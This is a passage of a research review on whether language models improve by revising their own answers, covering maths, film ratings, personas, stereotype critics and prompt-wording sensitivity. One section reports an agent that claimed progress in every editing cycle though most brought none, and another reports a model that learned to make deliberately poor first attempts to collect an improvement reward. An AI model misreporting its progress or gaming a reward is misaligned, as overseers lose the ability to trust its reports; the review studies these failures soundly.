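An appendix adds two newer models, whose mathematics scores also fell slightly. GPT-5-mini went from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These models were tested only on mathematics, so the much larger loss on film ratings has been shown only for models from 2024 and early 2025.

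To test whether reflection does better than simply answering again, Tao and colleagues also had the models answer afresh without seeing their first answers, and repeated both conditions ten times. On film ratings, reflection was significantly worse than a fresh answer for every model. In mathematics, it made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude's accuracy. They write that reflection never produced a significant improvement, but their results show a significant rise in Claude's accuracy on event order, from 53.0% to 54.8% (*p* = 0.002).

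Having people and models revise one another's answers showed that poor first answers weren't the cause. People made answers better, or at least no worse, almost regardless of who had written them. Models made other models' film ratings worse in nearly every pairing. They mostly improved people's ratings, which were less accurate to begin with.

### Distributional flattening

Tao and colleagues call the film-rating result "distributional flattening". They suggest that a model usually gives ratings within a narrow range, and that a second pass pulls its answer back towards that range. A scathing review might get a 2 on the first pass and a 4 on the second.

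The evidence that revision pulls explanations toward the model's usual answer comes from the mathematics task. The researchers turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings of several fresh explanations of the same question to represent the usual answer. In all five models, the revised explanation was closer to this average than the first one. People's explanations moved slightly away from it. The researchers note that anchoring on the earlier text or a general loss of variation could also fit the data.

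Another reason for caution is that the embeddings don't measure the kind of pull that would make ratings worse. Fresh film ratings were about as accurate as first ones (Claude's errors were 1.592 and 1.594), and moving equally good guesses towards their own average can't raise the mean squared error. A pull towards the model's usual rating of *the same review* would therefore do no harm. The damage would require a pull towards the rating the model gives *most* reviews.

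Part of the loss came from the prompt, which described the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the models to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised far less often, and the loss on film ratings shrank but did not disappear.

### Whether a gain requires new information

Tao and colleagues also offer a general explanation for both results. They argue that without external information, a second pass can't reduce uncertainty about the truth, because the model is given only the question and an answer it derived from that question. That would be correct for a perfect reasoner, who would already have inferred everything possible from the question.

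Real reasoners are limited by effort as well as by information. The question "What are the prime factors of 8,051?" contains everything needed to answer it, and someone who fails at first may find 83 and 97 after another minute. The people in the experiment improved on all three tasks, though they received nothing that the models didn't. The majority vote in Huang and colleagues' experiment also gained more than 11 points without any outside information. The argument therefore can't explain why the models failed to improve.

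The paper's measure of "information gain" does not test the argument either. In the mathematics task it equals log₂(*p*₂/*p*₁), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the correct answer on the first and second pass. Doubling that probability counts as one bit whether the improvement came from a new fact or from more careful work. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure only restates accuracy and squared error on a common scale.

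A more direct test varies the amount of computation and keeps the information fixed. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, followed every multiple-choice answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens for its reply, the small model Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. However, the first answer was a single letter with no working, so the second pass was the model's first chance to reason. Letting it reason at the start might have produced the same gain.

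The strongest counter-evidence is in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), in which five models revised their answers without feedback. The largest gains were on SAT, a puzzle that involves assigning "true" or "false" to variables so that a logical formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Depending on the model, revision changed between 0% and 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

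The benefit shrank where answers were harder to check. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single first answer, so they can't rule out that several independent attempts would have done as well. But the models rarely changed correct SAT answers to wrong ones, which suggests that they were actually checking their solutions.

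Accuracy may rise sharply after revision even if the draft contributes nothing. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, had Gemini Flash revise GPT-4o mini's answers to PhD-level science questions, and accuracy rose from 33.3% to 87.4%. Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered the questions alone, and 90.4% when it was given a meaningless placeholder to revise. In programming, the stronger model solved significantly more problems when it started from an empty code template than when it started from the weaker model's draft. When the weaker model revised the stronger model's drafts, good drafts usually helped.

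### Feedback from outside the model

Tao and colleagues gave the models the least possible external feedback, telling them only whether each mathematics answer was right or wrong. All five scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided reflection. Much of the gain came from keeping right answers, which the models did at least 97% of the time. They were worse at correcting wrong ones. With one of four options ruled out, a random guess would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 37.2%, while GPT-4o was at chance and Llama and Mistral corrected only about 17%. The weaker models apparently often kept an answer they had been told was wrong or switched to another plausible wrong answer.

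More detailed feedback can be enough for a strong model. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (September 2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in 17.4%. The quality of the first draft doesn't explain these gaps. When two models revised the same drafts, all written by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM-4 itself in 8.3%. In failed attempts, models often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

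An agent may also solve a task once and fail it the next time. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), 76.9% of repaired mistakes stayed repaired at the next encounter when the agent kept a lesson from the repair, compared with 52.4% when it only retried.

### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also use an answer key during training, so that the finished model does not need one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started with a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash whose accuracy on competition mathematics dropped from 52.6% to 41.4% on a second attempt. The prompt for that attempt included a warning that there might be an error, which probably encouraged unnecessary changes.

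Training on examples of successful corrections barely helped. The best version gained 1.8 points on the second attempt, and another learned to repeat its first answer. Kumar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in two stages. The first rewarded correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, which prevented the model from learning only to improve its first answer. The second rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The trained model gained about 4.4 points between attempts, while the original had lost 11.2, an improvement of 15.6 points. In programming, the improvement was 9.1 points.

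Rewarding a model for improving on its first attempt can backfire. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) did this with a model that writes code for charts, and the model learned to produce extremely poor first attempts. *Learning to Correct* (2026) avoids this incentive by scoring the attempts separately, rewarding the first for being right and the second for repairing a known failure.

### When to keep the first answer

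Without feedback or special training, the formula for Δ gives a simple rule. A second pass raises accuracy only if

*a* < *c*/(*c* + *h*).

In one of Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B reviewed its answers to science questions, correcting 36.8% of the wrong ones and changing 12.8% of the right ones to wrong. At those rates, reflection improves accuracy only if fewer than 74.2% of the first answers are right. The model had got 76.6% right, so its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although a change of that size could be chance. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) similarly found that reflection tended to harm answers that were reliably right and to help with harder questions.

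The rule applies to a whole test, but a system in use has to decide about each answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, September 2026) compared three policies across 82 combinations of model and task: always keep the first answer, always revise, or let a small classifier, called a gate, decide from signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer. Always revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

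The gate sometimes worked well. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose from 80.8% to 86.0% with the gate. In other cases the gate blocked a large gain. On causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the gate. Even when Zhang chose one policy for each combination, final accuracy was lower than first-answer accuracy in 10 of the 82 combinations.

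These figures are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every result that the gate's training and test questions were separate. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. Revising raised Llama-3.1-8B's score in school mathematics from 17.4% to 43.0%, but the older Llama-2 scored 62.0% on its first answers in Huang and colleagues' tests. Much of Llama-3.1-8B's gain may have come from fixing a poor first prompt or answer format.

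### Loops that mistake stagnation for progress

An unnecessary revision can do more harm in a task that lasts hours than in a single answer, because the agent can build on its own mistakes. In July 2026, Park and Choi had an agent edit a website over six cycles to attract more sign-ups. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated the number of sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps. They varied who decided whether to keep each change, and ran the experiment three times for each arrangement. The site started with about 33 sign-ups.

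| Who decided | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought none. In one run, it raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 in three cycles by removing obstacles and adding a clear button. It then added testimonials and other standard marketing devices and reported progress each time, but sign-ups ended at 91. The stronger model read every file and change, but it accepted harmful edits and rejected 38% of the real improvements. The simulator's 0% is true by definition because it accepted only changes that raised its own count.

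The stronger model's errors came from the information available to it. On a second task, which required meeting five listed requirements, it accepted no useless changes, while the agent judging its own work still accepted them half the time. The amount of detail in the feedback mattered less. When the simulator returned only "accepted" or "rejected" instead of the sign-up figures, the final average was 110.0, close to the original 113.0.

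These averages are rough because each version had only three runs. The simulator was a simple formula, so a sensible edit could fail because of the formula's weights rather than how real visitors behave. In one case, the agent removed the email verification step and the count went up. The stronger model had rejected that change because it would mostly add unverified accounts, and many website owners would consider rejecting it the better decision.

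## Reflection applied to personas: steadier, fairer or neither

A simulated farmer's opinion can't be marked right or wrong like a mathematics answer, so a reflection step applied to a persona needs some other standard. Researchers have combined personas and reflection to keep a persona consistent, reduce stereotypes and improve play in games. The results depend heavily on whether the reflection step used outside information, a written standard or only the model's own draft. Some of the gains may come from extra computation, as with other methods in which a model revises its answer.

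### A reflection written in advance

*IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-reflection" in an unusual sense, for a first-person text of at most 50 tokens that the researchers optimise and then place in the prompt. For a character who values security, one line is "I mediate conflicts to maintain harmonious team dynamics." The text works as a persona prompt. All the revising happens before the model starts its task, and the model does not review a draft.

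The optimisation repeats a cycle five times:

1. It starts from ten candidate reflections for a trait, originally written by GPT-4o.
2. The model describes how someone with each reflection would behave, then condenses the candidates into one short text.
3. With that text in the prompt, the model answers sample tasks, and an evaluator scores how strongly each answer expresses the trait.
4. The model uses the scored answers to write new candidates, and the best-scoring one leads into the next round.

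In symbols, the method looks for the reflection *e* that maximises

TC(*e*, *E*) + β *I*(*v*; *y* | *x*).

The first term, the total correlation, is high when *e* captures what the candidates *E* have in common. The second, the mutual information, is high when the answer *y* to a task *x* reveals the trait *v*. The weight β was 1. The evaluator was a scoring rule for questionnaires and each dataset's own scorer for other tasks, so the loop's standard came from outside the model.

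Bai and colleagues tested values, moral concerns and the Big Five personality traits with questionnaires different from those used in the optimisation, and with tasks such as writing stories. The table gives average scores out of 100. Anthology puts a life story in the prompt, and EvoPrompt repeatedly mutates and recombines versions of a prompt to improve it.

| Model | No trait prompt | Anthology | EvoPrompt | IROTE |
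|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 74.5 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9 | 70.3 | 73.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

IROTE's lead of 18 to 21 points over the first column includes any gain that simply asking for the trait would have produced. EvoPrompt is a fairer comparison because it also works in rounds and ran under the same configuration, which controls for much of the extra computation. IROTE beats EvoPrompt by 5.0 points on Mistral, 2.3 on Qwen and about 1 on GPT-4o.

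These scores show that a trait carries over from questionnaires to other tasks, which is one kind of steadiness, but not whether a character answers the same question the same way twice. A stronger trait also counts as a better result. In one test, Qwen had to finish a story about shocked visitors in an art gallery. With IROTE's reflection on sanctity, it described a glass mosaic that inspired reverence. With a life story about a preacher's child, it described a blasphemous painting that made the narrator question their faith. Bai and colleagues count the second answer as a failure because it contradicts the trait, but a devout person could easily have written it.

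### Reviewing replies in character

Bhat, Shukla and Karande (2025), in *Know Thyself*, tested something closer to ordinary reflection. They gave persona agents four kinds of prompt: a direct question, step-by-step reasoning, ReAct (which alternates reasoning with actions) and Reflexion. They describe Reflexion as asking the model to look for mistakes in its earlier responses and revise them. Their description does not include the outside score that the original Reflexion uses.

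The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the persona's own name, age and gender.

| Prompt | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 49.6 | 68.4 | 75.2 | 39.1 |
| Step by step | 65.1 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 64.5 |
| ReAct | 60.8 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 61.6 |
| Reflexion | 62.1 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 |

Reflexion beat asking directly in every model, but so did step-by-step reasoning, which scored higher than Reflexion in two models and within 1.4 points of it in the others. Most of the gain therefore probably came from letting the model work through the question. Many of the questions were small puzzles, such as how many birthdays the persona would have celebrated if it held a party once every five years, so a wrong answer may be bad arithmetic rather than a lapse in the persona.

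On other questions, a judge model and human experts rated how well the answers fitted the persona's profile, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across three models and three sets of questions, the judge's ratings were lower with Reflexion than with the direct prompt in all nine comparisons, and the experts' ratings were lower in seven. Most of the drops were below 0.3 points, but there is no sign that reflection brought the agents closer to their profiles.

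Models can also overuse a persona by working its details into conversations where they don't belong. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (Shin, Lee and Lim, 2026) studies this problem. In one example, the partner asks about knitting and the model brings up a tattoo. In the self-refinement condition, the model was given the persona, the conversation and its first reply, judged whether the reply was appropriate, and rewrote it. The prompt didn't define "appropriate" or supply any outside information.

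The table gives the overuse score, which runs from 0 to 1 (lower is better). PersonaChat uses one-sentence facts about a person, and MBTI-S2Conv uses longer descriptions.

| Model and dataset | First reply | Step by step | Self-refinement | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, PersonaChat | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.913 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1, MBTI-S2Conv | 0.861 | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5, PersonaChat | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.889 | 0.718 |
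| Qwen2.5, MBTI-S2Conv | 0.827 | 0.772 | 0.825 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek, PersonaChat | 0.777 | 0.730 | 0.775 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek, MBTI-S2Conv | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.656 |

Self-refinement hardly changed the score, and in two cases made it worse. Step-by-step reasoning did better in all six rows, so extra computation before the reply helped more than reviewing it afterwards.

Shin and colleagues suggest that models treat every persona detail as an instruction to follow. If so, the critic has the same problem as the writer, because it reads the same list. Their steering method instead computes the average difference between the model's activations for prompts with the whole persona and for prompts with only the details relevant to the conversation, then subtracts it while the model writes. This worked much better, but it relied on topic labels to identify the relevant details, and the self-refining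 model didn't have those labels.

The overuse score is a rough guide. In one check, three people rated each reply and agreed only slightly on which were appropriate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.155, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the score tracked human ratings weakly. The usual persona-consistency scores can reward overuse, so a reviser that inserted the same persona detail into every reply would look consistent. In conversations where the partner's topic had nothing to do with the persona, one such score rose from 0.52 to 0.92 when the researchers supplied the whole persona instead of one irrelevant detail. The overuse score also rose, from 0.82 to 0.90.

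### A record to check against

A written record of what is true of a character gives a critic more to check replies against. *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (Li and Wu, 2026) describes a company's system with a fixed record of each character's identity, traits and world, and a written list of errors. After test conversations, the system diagnoses failures and proposes edits to the character's memory, its instructions or the rule that selects context for each reply. It keeps an edit only if new tests show an improvement. These edits carry over to later conversations, unlike the timed reminders used against drift.

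The researchers tested 50 characters on five models, holding two 100-round conversations for each pairing. The share of bad replies fell from 14.00% to 4.94%. In 600 blind comparisons, human judges preferred the new system 294 times and the old one 119 times, with 187 ties.

The improvement is large, but the test didn't isolate the effect of reflection. Li and Wu compared the complete system only with the company's existing one, not with an alternative that had the same computing budget. The test was internal and used AI-generated conversation partners, and it counted formatting errors and speaking for the user as bad replies, along with lapses of character. Li and Wu also pooled the results over all rounds, so the figures don't show whether the persona faded more slowly.

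*Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (2026) uses a cleaner design for personas based on real users. The model predicts a user's known answers, receives a list of its errors and rewrites the persona to fix them. The researchers compare no persona, a persona from one pass and a persona from repeated passes on the same test questions, which are kept out of the rewriting process. Only the persona text differs, so any change in accuracy comes from that text. This method depends on having the user's real answers to check against, which nobody has for a fictional character.

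### Critics that look for stereotypes

A stereotype is easier to define in advance than a good performance of a character, so critics that check for stereotypes usually get a written standard. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge a writer by dialect. They wrote 15 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, such as "I'm trying to save money and get my life together" and "I'm tryna stack some money and get my life right." For each sentence, the models did eight tasks, such as choosing adjectives for the writer or deciding whether to trust them. The only persona in the experiment was a role for the model itself.

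The researchers compared four arrangements:

- The baseline had no system prompt.
- The fairness role told the model that it was "an unbiased linguistic analyst" and should ignore dialect and stereotypes.
- The step-by-step prompt told the model to check whether its judgement rested on the content or on the phrasing.
- In the critique team, one agent answered, another looked for unsupported or stereotyped inferences, and a third revised the answer.

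A judge model rated the bias of every output from 1 to 10. The table gives the average rating for African American English minus the average for Standard American English, so 0 means equal treatment.

| Model | Baseline | Fairness role | Step by step | Critique team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

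All three methods reduced Claude's gap between African American English and standard English. At baseline, given a choice between "software engineer" and "janitor", Claude chose "janitor" for 14 of the 15 African American English sentences and 8 of the 15 standard ones. With the fairness role, it chose "software engineer" for six of the African American English sentences, up from one. Llama's gap grew with both single-agent methods. After step-by-step reasoning, it trusted 14 of the 15 standard English writers and 2 of the 15 African American English writers, compared with 11 and 7 at baseline. Phi-4 Mini showed little bias at baseline.

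The critique team had the smallest gap in every model, but some of the differences could be due to chance. If the judge scored all 120 outputs for each dialect and the scores are independent, the drop in Claude's gap from 2.03 to 0.38 is more than three standard errors. The drop in Llama's gap from 1.19 to 0.51 is less than two, and the difference between Claude's fairness role and its critique team is less than one. The true standard errors may be smaller because the sentences were matched.

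The team also used three model calls where the other arrangements used one. Ullasci and colleagues didn't test a team with a neutral critic, so they can't separate the effect of the anti-stereotype standard from the effect of revision itself. But Llama's result shows that more reasoning isn't enough, even with an instruction to check for dialect bias. The gap can also be low because a model refuses to answer. Claude refused some tasks with the step-by-step prompt, and a refusal treats both dialects equally but gives the user no information.

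Borah and Mihalcea (2024), in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, tested reflection in groups of agents whose personas consisted only of a name and a gender. The agents divided up work that included stereotypically male and female tasks. In a computer lab, for example, two men and two women had to divide repairs and record-keeping. Each agent proposed an assignment, discussed it for two rounds and gave a final version. The bias score is the share of stereotypical assignments minus the share of reversed ones, such as women doing all the repairs and men all the record-keeping.

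Discussion alone worsened the score, which rose from 0.53 to 0.57 in GPT-3.5, from 0.44 to 0.55 in GPT-4 and from 0.51 to 0.52 in Mistral 7B. These rounds used extra computation without a standard for fairness, so they partly serve as the control that the dialect experiment lacked.

For the reflection step, the researchers gave agents a definition of implicit bias in task assignment, sometimes with examples, and told them to criticise and redo their first proposals. This reduced stereotyping, but fine-tuning on labelled examples reduced it more. Combining the two brought GPT-3.5's score down to 0.01 in new scenarios. The agents had no outside information about any particular scenario when they criticised their proposals, but the definition came close to specifying which assignments the researchers wanted.

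After reflecting, GPT-4 overcorrected. Its scores became negative, meaning it tended to give women the stereotypically male tasks and men the stereotypically female ones. This removed the stereotype, but GPT-4 was still assigning work by gender. GPT-4 could not be fine-tuned at the time. All three models are now old, so current ones may not overcorrect.

### Reflection between rounds of a game

In a repeated game, the critic gets outside information automatically, because each round shows what the other players did and what everyone earned. *Assessing Behavioral Alignment of Personality-Driven Generative Agents in Social Dilemma Games* (Bose, Ogg and colleagues, 2024), an early study of models from 2024 or before, varied agents' Big Five profiles and whether they could reflect on past rounds. The agents played two social dilemmas, which are games like the one with the two factories.

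In Bose and colleagues' study, the strength of the assigned traits influenced how agents played, and the agents' behaviour partly resembled that of people in earlier studies. The abstract gives no separate effect for reflection. The study is therefore evidence that personality prompts can change play, but it leaves open whether reflection improved it.

"Improved" could also mean either earning more points or acting more like the persona. Suppose an agreeable factory owner does not pollute, earns 1 point while the polluting neighbour earns 4, and then reflects. An owner who asks how to earn more will consider polluting, which would have brought 2 points, while one who asks what an agreeable person would do next may keep the factory clean. The first kind of reflection may raise earnings but weaken the persona.

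*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) includes two kinds of reflection prompt. With one, the agent considers how its persona would approach economic games, given its traits and past actions. With another, it considers which strategy would maximise its own long-term earnings and whether a past decision could have earned more. The earnings prompt also introduces a goal, so a fair control would give the same goal to agents that don't reflect.

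### A hypothesis: steadier and more alike

If revision pulls answers towards the model's usual ones, as in the flattened distribution of film ratings, it could make personas both more consistent and less individual. None of these studies tested this hypothesis directly.

A simple model shows how. Let *y* be a persona's first answer on a numerical scale, *m* the model's usual answer and λ the strength of the pull, between 0 and 1. The revised answer is

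*y*′ = (1 − λ)*y* + λ*m*.

Suppose two personas average 2 and 4, the model's usual answer is 3, and each persona's answers vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the averages move to 2.5 and 3.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.4, so each persona's answers are more consistent, but the two averages are half as far apart.

Reliability and R-squared would not change, because the differences between personas and the variation between runs shrink by the same factor. A researcher would notice the shrinkage only by reporting the raw spread between personas.

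The evidence is mixed on whether reflection pulls personas toward the model's ordinary manner. Bhat and colleagues found slightly lower profile ratings with Reflexion, which fits this hypothesis. They also found that different personas gave similar answers to open questions, but this happened with every kind of prompt, so reflection can't be the main cause. Shin and colleagues' results count against a strong pull, because self-refinement left most irrelevant persona details in place.

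IROTE suggests that the direction in which reflection shifts answers depends on what the critic rewards, since its evaluator moved answers away from the default and towards the trait. The method could still make characters less individual, because it produces one text per trait and is designed to drop details that the candidates don't share. A hundred characters who value security would all receive the same few lines. The stereotype experiments provide little evidence about this loss, because their prompts contain almost no individual detail, and two agents who differ only in name and gender should be treated alike.

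A direct test would give many detailed personas the same questions several times and compare three sets of answers: first answers, revised answers, and fresh second answers with the same computing budget. If the hypothesis is right, revision would reduce both the variation between runs and the distance between personas more than a fresh attempt does. The hypothesis would be wrong if revision made each persona's answers steadier between runs but left the personas as far apart as before.

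## Changed wording: overfitting to the pattern of a prompt

Even a careful comparison of first and revised answers would use particular prompts and questions, and its result might hold only for those, for three reasons. A model may react to the surface form of a prompt, so that "a Hispanic woman" and "Ms. Garcia" produce different characters. A designer may adjust a prompt until the output matches one set of data, but the match may disappear on the next set. Or a test may be easier than it looks because the prompt or the training data already contains the answers. Prompt-pattern overfitting covers the first two. Rewording a prompt can reveal that a model depends on its surface form, but a prompt tuned to one test may still work however it is reworded and then fail on a new task. Neither rewording the prompt nor testing it on a new task helps much if the model has memorised the character it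 is playing.

### A label, a name or an interview

Lutz and colleagues took persona prompts from 47 earlier papers and found that they differed mainly in how they introduced the persona and how they identified its group. Some assigned the role directly ("You are…"), some described a third person ("Think of…"), and some stated the identity in the questions and answers of an interview. The prompts identified the group by a label ("a Hispanic woman"), by a category with a value ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only by a title and surname. The researchers tried all nine combinations on five open models. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups defined by race and gender, and answered 100 survey questions for eight of those groups.

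In all five models, surnames and interviews produced the fewest "marked" words, which set a group apart from white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for most non-white ones. The number of marked words also became more equal across groups. For self-descriptions, the table shows the standard deviation of this number across groups, estimated by the researchers' regression, and how much each change reduced it.

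| Model | Direct label | Change with a surname | Change with an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3 | −5.9 | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | −3.2 | −2.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 12.7 | −7.3 | −4.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6.9 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.7 | −11.4 | −10.0 |

Each template came in two phrasings, and switching between them made no significant difference to this spread in any model. A researcher who tried only a light paraphrase would have wrongly concluded that the results were robust to changes in wording.

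The effect on language was larger. When OLMo-2-32B received the direct label "Hispanic", 72.2% of its self-descriptions were not in English, although the whole prompt was in English. With a surname or an interview, the figure was zero. Llama-3.1-8B, however, switched language slightly more often with the interview (12.6% against 8.3%).

Wording had less effect on agreement with survey data. OLMo-2-7B came closest to real opinion, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.14 for a direct label and 0.12 for a label in an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. With surnames the distance was 0.14 in every format, so in this model only the free-text results favour names. Llama-3.3-70B did worse than random answers, mainly because it put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single option in 88% of cases.

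Surnames may reduce stereotyping partly because they convey less about the group. Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and described one "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. A description of a Parisian will contain few stereotypes of Black Americans, but it doesn't represent them more accurately. The interview format is easier to recommend because it states the identity as plainly as the direct label does and also improved the survey results.

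The choice of cue can also determine what a study of bias against users concludes. In an example from *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B answered a yes-or-no question about health. Without any information about the user, it answered yes. When the prompt gave the user's name, it answered yes for men and no for women. When the user wrote "I am" followed by a gender, it answered no for everyone, and when the only clue was an earlier conversation, it answered yes for everyone. Only a researcher using names would report a gender gap. Across seven models and over ten million responses, average answers correlated strongly between cues, but the differences between groups often did not agree from cue to cue and were larger with explicit labels. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*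 (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit labels, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

### Reusing a measured persona effect

If wording matters this much, a persona effect measured with one prompt may not predict the effect with another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this with 57 attributes, from age to tolerance of risk. Each question had two possible answers, A and B. The effect of changing an attribute from value *v*₂ to value *v*₁ was

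*d* = log[*p*(A | *v*₁) / *p*(B | *v*₁)] − log[*p*(A | *v*₂) / *p*(B | *v*₂)].

For example, if a risk-loving persona chooses A with probability 0.8 and a cautious one with probability 0.5, *d* is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39.

The researchers learned the pattern of effects under one wording and used it to predict answers to new questions under another. In all six models they tested, a pattern learned from the new wording predicted these answers significantly better than the original pattern did. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often made the predictions only a little worse.

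Similar patterns across wordings were poor evidence that a result would hold under a new wording. Zhou and colleagues also estimated how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. These estimates correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 between wordings, but much of that came from an average they all shared. With that average subtracted, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

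### Examples that resemble the task

An example in an agent's prompt may contain most of the solution, whereas the examples in Zhou and colleagues' prompts mostly showed the model how to answer. In the ReAct format, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, a prompt for the household simulator ALFWorld contains two solved tasks, such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet. Lines of reasoning ("Now I find a spraybottle") alternate with commands ("go to cabinet 1"), and the model continues in the same format for a new task. ALFWorld has six task types, and both examples are always of the same type as the new task.

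Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) changed one feature of the examples at a time to find out what made the format work, as reported in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* The table gives success rates in per cent from the preprint *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024).

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
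|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All reasoning moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Order of the reasoning reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Reasoning replaced by a placebo | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions added and explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
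| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The placebo was a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. It contained nothing about the task, yet the three GPT models did about as well with it as with real reasoning, or better. Moving all the reasoning to the start also helped them, so their success did not depend on alternating reasoning with actions. The type of task in the examples mattered most. When both examples came from a different type of task, no model solved more than 6.6% of the tasks.

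Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning has minimal influence, but Claude's result is an exception. It solved 34 of 60 tasks with the original examples and 18 with the placebo, a drop of about three standard errors. Explanations of the failed actions lowered its score just as much, even though they were relevant, so something besides useful content also mattered. The placebo examples still contained the correct actions, so the models had a full solution to copy.

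Two further tests make it less likely that unfamiliar commands fully explain the drop with examples of another type. A model that has only seen examples of moving objects may not know the command for heating one. But when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%, although the task needed no new command. When the examples showed how to heat something, which includes putting it in a microwave, its success at simply putting objects down fell from 18% to zero.

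Using the synonym "cupboard" in the examples where the simulator used "cabinet" almost eliminated GPT-3.5 Turbo's successes but did not harm GPT-3.5 Instruct. Turbo may have failed because it copied "cupboard" into its commands, which the simulator then rejected. If so, its low score reflects a failure to adapt vocabulary rather than to plan.

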